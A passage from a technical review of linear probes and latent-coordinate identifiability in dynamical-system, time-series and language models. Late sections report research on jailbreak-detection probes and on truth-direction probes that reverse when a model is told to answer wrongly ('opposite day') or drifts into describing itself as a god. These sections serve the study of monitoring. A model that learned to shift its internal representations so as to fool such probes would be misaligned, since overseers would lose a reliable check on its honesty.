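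In environments outside the training range, Meta-iLaD's correlations stayed at 0.97 or higher, while its forecast errors rose by 51 to 83 per cent. If these are ordinary linear correlations pooled across all environments, a correlation of 0.98 corresponds to an R² of 0.96 for one linear probe. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because Ye and colleagues did not train a probe in some environments and test it in others.

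The results depend heavily on training. Ye and colleagues normally begin by training the state encoder to reconstruct frames, then gradually switch to forecasting. In an *ablation*, a test with part of the method removed, they skipped this warm-up, and the correlation for the pendulum's state fell from 1.00 to 0.26, even though all environments still shared one decoder. Identifiability theorems describe models that fit the data distribution perfectly, and a poorly trained network may be far from that.

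The choice of context mattered less. Inferring c from the query sequence lowered the correlation for c from 0.98 to 0.91, and to 0.88 outside the training range. Environment labels worked about as well as context sequences in familiar environments, but a model that relies on them has no label for a new environment.

Meta-iLaD had a forecast error of 19.5 on real motion-capture recordings of five people walking, compared with 32.1 for IDF. Each person was treated as an environment. For a person left out of training, the errors were 78.7 for Meta-iLaD and 118 for IDF. The true latent variables in these recordings are unknown, so the errors measure forecasting and not identifiability.

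Ye and colleagues also tried the method on a real double pendulum without knowing where the environment changed. They used the preceding windows as context for the next one, which assumes that the dynamics change slowly. The method's latent states agreed better between training runs than those of NCTRL, a model with switching regimes. Ye and colleagues expect the method to perform worse near an abrupt change, where the context would come from the old environment.

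### Equation parameters from video

A model can also tie its coordinates to a known equation of motion. In *On Parameters of Nonlinear Scalar Dynamics from Video*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train an encoder that reduces each video frame to a single number ẑ. They choose the form of the equation beforehand and fit its parameters together with the encoder, without a decoder. Their theory assumes that ẑ = f(z), where z is the true position and f is the same in every clip. A fixed camera and constant lighting make this plausible, but the assumption excludes any ambiguity that varies between windows.

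The equation then restricts f. Suppose that the true motion and the fitted motion follow

z″ + a(z)z′ + b(z) = 0

ẑ″ + â(ẑ)ẑ′ + b̂(ẑ) = 0

where primes on z and ẑ denote rates of change over time. By the chain rule, ẑ′ = f′(z)z′ and ẑ″ = f′(z)z″ + f″(z)(z′)². Substituting these into the fitted equation, and writing v for the velocity z′, gives

f″(z)v² + f′(z)[â(ẑ) − a(z)]v + b̂(ẑ) − f′(z)b(z) = 0

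At a given position, this is a quadratic equation in v. A quadratic with three different solutions must have all its coefficients equal to zero. If the videos show the object passing each position at three different velocities, f″ is therefore zero everywhere, and

ẑ = λz + τ

for some constants λ and τ.

This result fixes the shape of f but not the units. The cubic Duffing equation, which can describe a spring that stiffens as it stretches, shows the consequence:

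z″ + δz′ + αz + βz³ = 0

Here τ must be zero, because a shift would introduce a squared term that the equation lacks. Substituting z = ẑ/λ and multiplying by λ gives

ẑ″ + δẑ′ + αẑ + (β/λ²)ẑ³ = 0

Rescaling the latent coordinate leaves the damping δ and the linear stiffness α unchanged, but it changes β. If β is 0.5 and the encoder doubles all positions, the fitted β is 0.125. The equivalent parameter values form an *orbit*, which for β contains every number with the same sign. Without further information, the videos therefore determine only the sign of β.

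One known distance resolves this. If two positions are 0.3 metres apart and their latent values differ by 0.6, the size of λ is 2 per metre, and multiplying the fitted β by 4 gives its value in physical units. Standardising the latent coordinate to unit variance would only replace one arbitrary scale with another that depends on the motion in the videos. If the equation also has a term γz⁵, its coefficient becomes γ/λ⁴. The ratio γ/β² therefore does not depend on λ, and the same distance calibrates both coefficients.

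Wang and colleagues fitted 100 models for each of several equations, with different starting positions and random seeds. In the Duffing fits, β varied with the learned scale λ as predicted, while δ and α stayed nearly constant. Each model used the same encoder for every clip. With a separate encoder for each window, λ could differ between windows, and the fitted β values would not be comparable without calibration.

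A model can recover positions accurately and still get the parameters wrong. In a simulation of a cart with air drag proportional to v|v|, the coordinate error was about 1 per cent whether the cart moved in one direction or both. The median error in the drag coefficient was 45 per cent when the cart moved in one direction and 1.3 per cent when it moved in both directions at two speeds. When the velocity is always positive, v|v| equals v², so the drag term and a curved coordinate change the equation in the same way.

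An equation with a v² term allows curved coordinates in general. Wang and colleagues correct for this by using the fitted equation to calculate a coordinate in which the v² term disappears. For a simulated pendulum, where the encoder received the sine of the angle as input, the correction lowered the coordinate error from 5.6 to 0.3 per cent.

They also tested the method on real videos. With gravity known, they estimated the length of a 0.50-metre pendulum as 0.515 metres. For a falling ball filmed from the side, using its diameter as the known distance, they estimated gravity as 9.37 m/s²; the true value is 9.81. The theory covers only systems with one position coordinate, so it does not apply to the double pendulum.

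### Probing eigenvalues or the environment variable

When a window-specific T(c) is possible, an analyst can train a probe on invariants, such as the eigenvalues of the transition matrix. In a nonlinear system, the matrix that describes small deviations from an equilibrium also has invariant eigenvalues. For the Duffing equation at z = 0, the eigenvalues r satisfy

r² + δr + α = 0

so their sum is −δ and their product is α. A linear probe can read the damping and the stiffness from these two numbers in any window, without having to sort the eigenvalues. It cannot read β, which has no effect on small deviations.

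A linear probe can also be trained on the environment variable c, which stays the same when the axes of z change. The coordinates of c are also arbitrary, but they are the same for every window because one frozen encoder computes c for all of them. If c is identifiable up to reordering, rescaling and shifting, as in Meta-iLaD's theorem, a linear probe can recover a physical parameter such as gravity when that parameter is one of the entries of the true c.

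Both options work for labels that describe a whole window. Neither the eigenvalues nor c gives the pendulum's position at a given moment, so a probe for its angle still needs state coordinates that are comparable across windows.

### Dynamical similarity analysis

An analyst may instead want to know whether two windows have the same dynamics at all. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, developed *dynamical similarity analysis* (DSA) for this comparison. It requires no labels and no matched time points. For each system, DSA stacks successive recordings, as subspace identification does, reduces them to r coordinates with a singular value decomposition, and fits a matrix A that predicts the next step. With enough delays, a linear model of this kind can approximate nonlinear dynamics. The distance between two systems is then

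d(A₁, A₂) = min ‖A₁ − CA₂C⁻¹‖

where the minimum is over all orthogonal matrices C, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

Because C must be orthogonal, the distance depends on how the coordinates are scaled. The damped oscillator's original transition matrix and its first Ho-Kalman fit describe the same system, but the distance between them is 0.27 because no rotation can undo the stretch. DSA's reduced coordinates are already *whitened*, meaning that they have identity covariance. Whitening the states of both oscillator models reduces the distance to zero. Ostrow and colleagues also allow C to be any invertible matrix when testing only whether two systems are equivalent. If each matrix has distinct eigenvalues, that distance can reach zero only if the two matrices have the same eigenvalues.

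DSA is designed to ignore the shape of the trajectories. Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 recurrent networks to remember the latest pulse on each of three channels. Procrustes distances between the hidden states grouped the networks by architecture, whereas DSA distances were close to zero. The small DSA distances agree with earlier findings that such networks all store the eight possible memories as stable points at the corners of a distorted cube. In another test, three types of network had indistinguishable average trajectories but different dynamics, and a linear classifier based on DSA distances separated them almost perfectly.

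*Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) argues that a DSA distance is nevertheless hard to interpret. Two systems f and g are *conjugate* if some invertible map h turns every trajectory of f into a trajectory of g, so that h(f(x)) = g(h(x)). If h is nonlinear, the matrices DSA fits to the two systems may be related by a non-orthogonal transform, and DSA then gives a nonzero distance between conjugate systems. This could happen if a sensor's response became nonlinear in one window while the process it measured stayed the same.

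Godara and colleagues showed this with a simple system that moves a fixed fraction of the way towards a resting point at each step. As they bent its coordinate by increasing amounts without changing the dynamics, the DSA distance, divided by the square root of the number of latent dimensions, rose from 0 to between 0.5 and 0.8. The distance given by their alternative, *conjugacy-based similarity analysis* (CSA), stayed below about 0.08. CSA searches over a chosen family of maps h and calculates the transform that each map implies. In every experiment, the family contained the true map, an advantage that an analyst with real data would rarely have.

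The opposite error is also possible, because different systems can have equivalent linear operators. One example compares random sequences of two symbols with random sequences of three, where the dynamics shift each sequence by one place. Godara and colleagues show that the exact linear operators for these systems are equivalent under a generalised rotation. But there are 2ⁿ sequences of two symbols that repeat every n steps and 3ⁿ sequences of three, so no invertible map can match the two systems.

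External inputs can also make the same dynamics look different across windows, for example if a motor drives the pendulum in only one of two windows. The Kempner Institute's *InputDSA* separates a system's own dynamics from the effects of external inputs before comparing systems.

Even when DSA correctly finds that two windows have the same dynamics, it may not show how to convert a probe between them. For the damped oscillator in whitened coordinates, infinitely many choices of C make the distance zero. The phase therefore remains unknown, as it did with NoMAD, and a probe converted with the wrong C can fail completely.

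## Linear probes on frozen time-series models

Developers train a *time-series foundation model* once, on recordings from many fields such as healthcare, finance and energy, and users apply it to new data, often without further training. Since every window passes through the same frozen weights, one linear probe should work on all of them unless the network changes its coordinates from window to window. Linear probes on these models often succeed, and the reported failures seem to come more from lost information than from rotated coordinates.

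### Reading process parameters from Chronos and MOMENT

Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025), in *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, probed Chronos and MOMENT, two publicly released transformer models. They generated series from seven simple processes: a first-order autoregressive (AR(1)) process, in which each value depends on the one before; a random walk; a linear trend; a sum of sine waves; a sine wave with an uneven time axis; a shift in level; and a shift in variance. For every layer, they pooled the hidden vectors into one vector per window and trained a linear probe to predict the parameter used to generate the series, such as the slope of the trend. They trained on 80 per cent of the windows and tested on the rest.

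Linear probes recovered the AR(1) coefficient, the slope and the level shifts with low error, and for most processes the error stopped falling after the second layer. Errors for variance shifts kept falling in deeper layers. Frequencies and uneven time axes were the hardest to recover linearly. Chronos did better than MOMENT on every process. The comparisons between layers and between models are more reliable than those between processes, because mean squared error depends on the units of the parameter.

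In two further tests, Pandey and colleagues applied trained probes to windows unlike the training data. When they cropped the windows to as little as a quarter of their length, errors rose, especially in the deeper layers, which draw on longer stretches of the series. They also combined two processes, by adding them or splicing segments together, and reported that the probes for the original parameters became less accurate.

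Yet the latent vector of a combined series was almost parallel to the sum of the vectors of its two parts, with cosines close to 1 in most layers. The two findings are compatible. Suppose every latent vector contains the same component of length 10, plus one of length 1 that describes its own series. If the individual components of the two parts and of the combined series are all perpendicular, the cosine is still 0.99, but a probe for either original process would fail on the combined series. Subtracting the average latent vector before computing the cosines would be a stricter test.

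### Changes of mean, variance and trend

In *Non-Stationarity in the Embedding Space of Time Series Foundation Models*, Choi, Shook and Dubrawski (2026) tested whether a change in a process within a window can be detected from a frozen model's embedding. They generated AR(1) windows of 128 steps in four classes: no change, a jump in the mean halfway through, a jump in the variance at the same point, and a linear trend. They then used a linear classifier to predict the class from the latent vector that Chronos2, MOMENT or TOTEM produced for each window. Unlike the other two models, TOTEM converts each series into a sequence of discrete tokens.

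Choi and colleagues compared these classifiers with two that used no foundation model. One used summary statistics such as the mean, quantiles and skewness. The other also used simple dynamic features, including the slope and the correlation between neighbouring values. The score is *macro-F1*, which combines missed cases and false alarms and averages over the classes. Random guessing among four equally common classes gives about 0.25. The last column comes from a separate regression that predicted the AR(1) coefficient φ.

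| Input to the linear probe | Strong change | Moderate change | Weak change | Weak change, 512 steps | R² for φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos2 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| MOMENT | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| TOTEM | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Summary statistics | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Statistics and dynamic features | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

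Both simple baselines beat all three models on strong changes. On moderate and weak changes, Chronos2 did best, but MOMENT was no better than about twenty hand-made features. The ranking of the three models stayed the same for windows of 64 to 512 steps and when φ varied randomly between windows.

The regression for φ is the more informative result about coordinates. With Chronos2, one set of weights reached an R² of 0.964 across windows with φ between 0.3 and 1.1, a range that runs from quickly fading correlations to explosive growth. For the probe trained on two windows in the first section, R² was cos²(θ/2), so a score of 0.964 would correspond to a rotation of only 22 degrees even if rotation caused all the error. This bound applies only to the direction that represents φ, and only to synthetic series like those used to fit the probe.

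Choi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on TOTEM's latent vectors, and its main error was to classify jumps in the mean as unchanged series. Training on these vectors let the classifier adjust to an arbitrary choice of axes, so TOTEM either discards part of the information about the jump or represents it nonlinearly.

### Per-window normalisation

Many forecasting models, including Chronos2, normalise their input before encoding it. In the usual version, the model subtracts the window's mean μ and divides by its standard deviation σ:

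x̃(t) = (x(t) − μ)/σ

Normalizing each window's offset and scale lets one network handle share prices and heart rates, but it makes the window x and the window 5x + 100 identical. The encoder must then return the same latent vector for both, so no probe on that vector can tell them apart. The probe fails because normalization removed the information, not because the latent space is rotated in an unknown way.

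Normalising a window preserves changes within it but loses some information about their size. In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, the unchanged process has a standard deviation of 0.075, and strong jumps in its mean are between 0.2 and 0.6. A jump of size Δ halfway through the window raises the overall standard deviation to √(0.075² + Δ²/4). After normalisation, a jump of 0.2 becomes 1.60, a jump of 0.6 becomes 1.94, and no jump can exceed 2. A probe can easily detect that the mean has changed but would struggle to estimate by how much. Normalisation alone cannot explain why TOTEM misses these jumps, since they remain large.

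To account for this problem, Pandey and colleagues normalised only the AR(1) series, the sine waves and the trends. They left level shifts, variance shifts and random walks in their original units because the size of the values carries the signal there. However, a probe can recover only the ratio of slope to noise from a normalised trend, because doubling both gives the same normalised series.

An analyst can restore the lost information by saving μ and σ and giving them to the probe together with the latent vector. This makes the window's level readable at once, but a linear probe still cannot convert other quantities to their original units. The last value in the window, for example, is

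x(T) = μ + σ x̃(T)

and σx̃(T) is a product of two inputs. Suppose that windows of electricity demand have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in spring, and a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 20 in winter. A probe that recovers x̃(T) perfectly and learns the spring conversion, 50 + 10x̃(T), has an error of 30 + 10x̃(T) in winter. If x̃(T) has mean 0 and variance 1 across windows, R² is −1.5. In effect, normalisation has changed the units separately for each window, although the encoder is frozen. This window-specific change is harmless only because the model records μ and σ and can undo it exactly.

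### Why coordinate-independent probes are polynomials

Multiplying σ by x̃(T) requires a probe of degree 2. Lee and Kondor prove that polynomials are the only simple probes that do not depend on the choice of axes. They consider families of continuous functions that have finite dimension, so that every member is a weighted sum of a fixed, finite list of functions. Each family must also contain f(Ax + b) whenever it contains f(x), for every invertible matrix A and shift b. Apart from the family that contains only zero, these families are exactly the polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes with an intercept are the polynomials up to degree 1.

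Other functions are excluded because stretching or shifting the axis would add infinitely many functions, none of them a weighted sum of the others. For example, stretching the axis turns eˣ into e²ˣ, e³ˣ and so on, and shifting it can move the hinge in max(0, x) to any point. By contrast, replacing x with ax + b in x² gives a²x² + 2abx + b², which is still a quadratic. In several dimensions, rotating the axes turns x₁² into a sum that includes x₁x₂, so the family must contain every product of two coordinates.

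The theorem counts against probes that use only a few selected coordinates. Lee and Kondor fitted two quadratic probes in 64 dimensions, one with all the products of coordinates and one with only the 50 most useful, then applied 20 random coordinate changes. They could convert the full probe exactly, apart from errors of about 10⁻¹¹. The sparse probe had to keep using the same 50 products in the new coordinates, and its average R² fell to −18.3.

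A full quadratic probe on a latent vector of 768 entries has almost 300,000 coefficients. Multiplying two linear readouts requires far fewer, and the product keeps its form under a change of axes because each readout becomes another linear readout. Lee and Kondor tried this on sentences processed by Pythia-410m, a small language model, where the probe had to judge whether a subject and a verb agree in number. They measured *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A linear combination of simpler probes reached 0.755, and the product form reached 0.955.

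### Comparing forecasters through anchor points

Even a probe from such a family needs different weights in each model. Kucukahmetler, Hemmann and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Geometry of Neural Forecasters*, studied a way to describe latent vectors that removes much of this difference. They trained several types of network, including multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), recurrent networks and transformers, to forecast seven dynamical systems, one of which was the Lorenz system, a set of three equations with chaotic solutions.

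They first froze each encoder and trained a linear ridge probe to recover the current state of the Lorenz system. On held-out data, R² was nearly perfect for every type of network. The networks nevertheless arranged their latent vectors differently, so Kucukahmetler and colleagues also computed *relative representations*. They chose 80 input windows as *anchors*, encoded them as a₁, …, a₈₀, and replaced each latent vector z with its similarities to them:

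r(z) = (cos(z, a₁), …, cos(z, a₈₀))

As with word vectors, rotations and uniform rescaling leave the cosines unchanged, so each weight of a probe on r(z) corresponds to a particular anchor window rather than an arbitrary axis. Both models must encode the same anchor windows. The similarity between an MLP's representation and that of the true Lorenz state was about 0.74 with shared anchors, but about zero with different ones.

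Kucukahmetler and colleagues standardise each latent coordinate separately before computing cosines, which weakens the invariance because this standardisation does not commute with a rotation. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have mean 0 and standard deviations of 3 and 1. Standardising turns the points (3, 1) and (3, −1) into (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees first gives both coordinates the same variance, so standardising only rescales the vectors uniformly and the cosine is 0.8. Whitening the latent vectors jointly would avoid this problem and also remove any stretching.

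Replacing absolute with relative coordinates modestly lowered the accuracy of the Lorenz probes, by an amount that depended on the type of network. Some loss is unavoidable because a cosine does not depend on the length of z. If the label is aᵀz, a linear probe on the relative representation can at best recover aᵀz/‖z‖. The probe cannot recover a label that depends only on the length, as the angular velocity would in DySIB's polar map of the pendulum. Eighty anchors can also represent at most 80 directions, fewer than the 256 latent dimensions of some of the MLPs.

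Kucukahmetler and colleagues tested transfer between models with decoders rather than probes. In a separate set of models with 32 anchors, they trained the decoders on relative representations and then connected encoders to decoders from other models without retraining. The table gives the mean squared forecast error on the Lorenz system. The data have roughly unit variance, so an error above 1 is worse than always predicting the average.

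| Encoder | Decoder | Absolute coordinates | Relative coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | MLP | 1.66 | 0.38 |
| Transformer | Transformer | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| MLP | Transformer | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| Transformer | MLP | 1.54 | 2.02 |

Relative coordinates improved results within each type of network but worsened them between types. The error between MLPs equals that of an ordinary MLP with its own decoder, which suggests that separately trained MLPs differ mainly by changes that the anchors remove. MLPs and transformers must differ in some other way, such as stretching or curvature, even though a linear probe can recover the Lorenz state from both.

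### Transferring a set of probes between models

A probe can carry over between two models that disagree in some directions, so Lee and Kondor compare only the directions that a given set of probes uses. Let each row of a matrix W hold the weights of one probe. Two hidden vectors h and h′ are equivalent if Wh = Wh′, and the *probe-visible quotient* is the space that remains after merging all equivalent vectors. For the Lorenz forecasters, three probes, one for each state variable, would give a three-dimensional quotient. The quotients of two forecasters would nearly coincide, because the probes recover the same three numbers from both.

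Lee and Kondor prove that if two sets of probes can express the same functions of the input, a unique linear map relates their quotients. In practice, they pass the same unlabelled inputs through both models and fit a ridge regression from the target model's hidden vectors to the source model's quotient. The source probes then work on the target model without labels from it.

They tested the method on language models by transferring 11 probes from Qwen-2.5-7B to Mistral-7B, which is from a different family. AUROC fell only from 0.975 to 0.972 for sentiment and from 0.976 to 0.926 for toxicity, but it fell from 0.974 to 0.669 for jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. The same transfer to a network with random weights gave AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.63, so the results for Mistral depend on what it had learned.

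The quotient also limits what can be transferred. When Lee and Kondor left a probe for privacy violations out of the set, its AUROC on Mistral was 0.677 through the quotient and 0.929 through a map fitted to the full hidden vectors. They count the lower score as an advantage because it indicates that the set of probes does not cover the concept. But the full map was also slightly more accurate on average for concepts that the set does cover, so the quotient is more useful for checking coverage than for improving accuracy.

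### The fixed-reader argument

All these methods deal with differences between models. Within a single frozen network, the remaining danger is that the network rotates its coordinates depending on the input. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the architecture of transformers prevents this for many features. Later parts of a transformer read the hidden vector h through fixed matrices, in the attention heads and in the output layer. Suppose that one of these readers extracts a feature as wᵀh. If two contexts c₁ and c₂ express the same value of the feature, then

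wᵀh(c₁) = wᵀh(c₂)

so the two hidden vectors can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. Since w does not change with the context, the feature must occupy the same subspace in every context.

This restates the condition CM = C from the first section, so the coordinates can change with the context only in directions that the fixed readers do not cover. The argument also applies to a forecasting model with a fixed linear output layer, but if the model normalises its input, the argument applies only to the normalised coordinates, not to the original units.

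The theorem proves less than its name, *Invariant Subspace Necessity*, suggests. Saurez and colleagues define the relevant features as those that one fixed linear function can recover in every context, which already assumes most of the conclusion. A feature that the network reads nonlinearly could still move, since a nonlinear layer can detect the context and adjust. They accept this limitation.

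Their main experiment supports the limitation as much as it supports the theorem. They trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97 and replaced the usual linear output layer with a nonlinear one. The network reached about 95 per cent accuracy, but a linear probe on the same hidden vectors reached only about 20 per cent. With some random seeds, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too. A nonlinear output layer therefore allows a linear arrangement but does not require one.

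They also found that directions carry over between different ways of expressing a concept. In LLaMA3-8B, they used the hidden vector of a word such as "France", without training, to classify phrases such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". Accuracy was 83 per cent for five countries and 52 per cent for six emotions. Both figures are well above chance, though they are probably inflated because they come from the best attention head for each task.

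### Truth directions that reverse during a conversation

The strongest apparent evidence against stable directions comes from long conversations. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions together with each possible answer and trained a linear classifier to separate true answers from false ones. They then told the model it was "opposite day" and it should answer every question wrongly. After a few exchanges, the classifier labeled false answers true and true answers false, even for basic science questions.

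This reversal can happen even if the coordinates stay fixed. Suppose the hidden vector has one coordinate t for whether an answer is true and another e for whether the model is expected to give it, each equal to 1 or −1. In ordinary conversation e = t, so a probe that computes 0.3t + 0.7e classifies every answer correctly. On opposite day e = −t, so the same probe gives 0.3t − 0.7t = −0.4t, which has the wrong sign for every answer. Training on both conditions would separate the two coordinates. Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the training data in their later experiments and found a direction that works in both conditions.

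*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a similar mixture of truth with the answer an instruction prescribes. It recommends scoring one frozen direction across conditions and reporting the results alongside those of refitted probes before concluding that a representation has changed.

The improved direction still failed in some conversations. Lampinen and colleagues replayed a conversation about whether a language model is conscious, and another in which a model comes to describe itself as a god. For questions about the topic, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, true and false answers swapped positions along the direction. For general science questions asked at the same point, the separation between true and false answers stayed roughly the same.

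That contrast rules out a common rotation of the hidden space, which would have affected both kinds of question. More likely, the content changed, and the model now represents different answers as correct for the role it is playing. This would also fit the much weaker reversal when the context was a story explicitly presented as science fiction. However, a coordinate change limited to one topic would produce the same scores. Refitting the probe on that topic would not distinguish the two explanations, because it would succeed in either case.

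*Don't Ask* (2026) provides evidence on gradual drift by tracking linear probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight language models over ten turns of conversation. The average wellbeing score fell by 0.63 standard deviations, which could mean that the represented state had changed or that the probe no longer measured it. To distinguish the two, the study instructed the models to adopt opposite extremes of each state. After the first turn, the probes still separated the extremes in all 32 combinations of model and concept, and the separation was significant in 31.

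The separation shrank for two concepts. For interest, it fell from 3.2 standard deviations in the first turn to 2.4 afterwards. Rotation alone would explain this drop if the direction had turned by about 41 degrees, since the separation along a fixed probe is proportional to the cosine of the angle. A weaker response to the instructions later in the conversation would also have reduced the separation. For wellbeing and focus, the study reports no loss of sensitivity, so changed content is the better explanation for most of the drift.

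These findings are compatible with the fixed-reader argument. To choose its next word, a language model needs a stable direction for the answer it is about to give, and that answer can change during a conversation. The argument does not imply that the same direction keeps tracking what is true.
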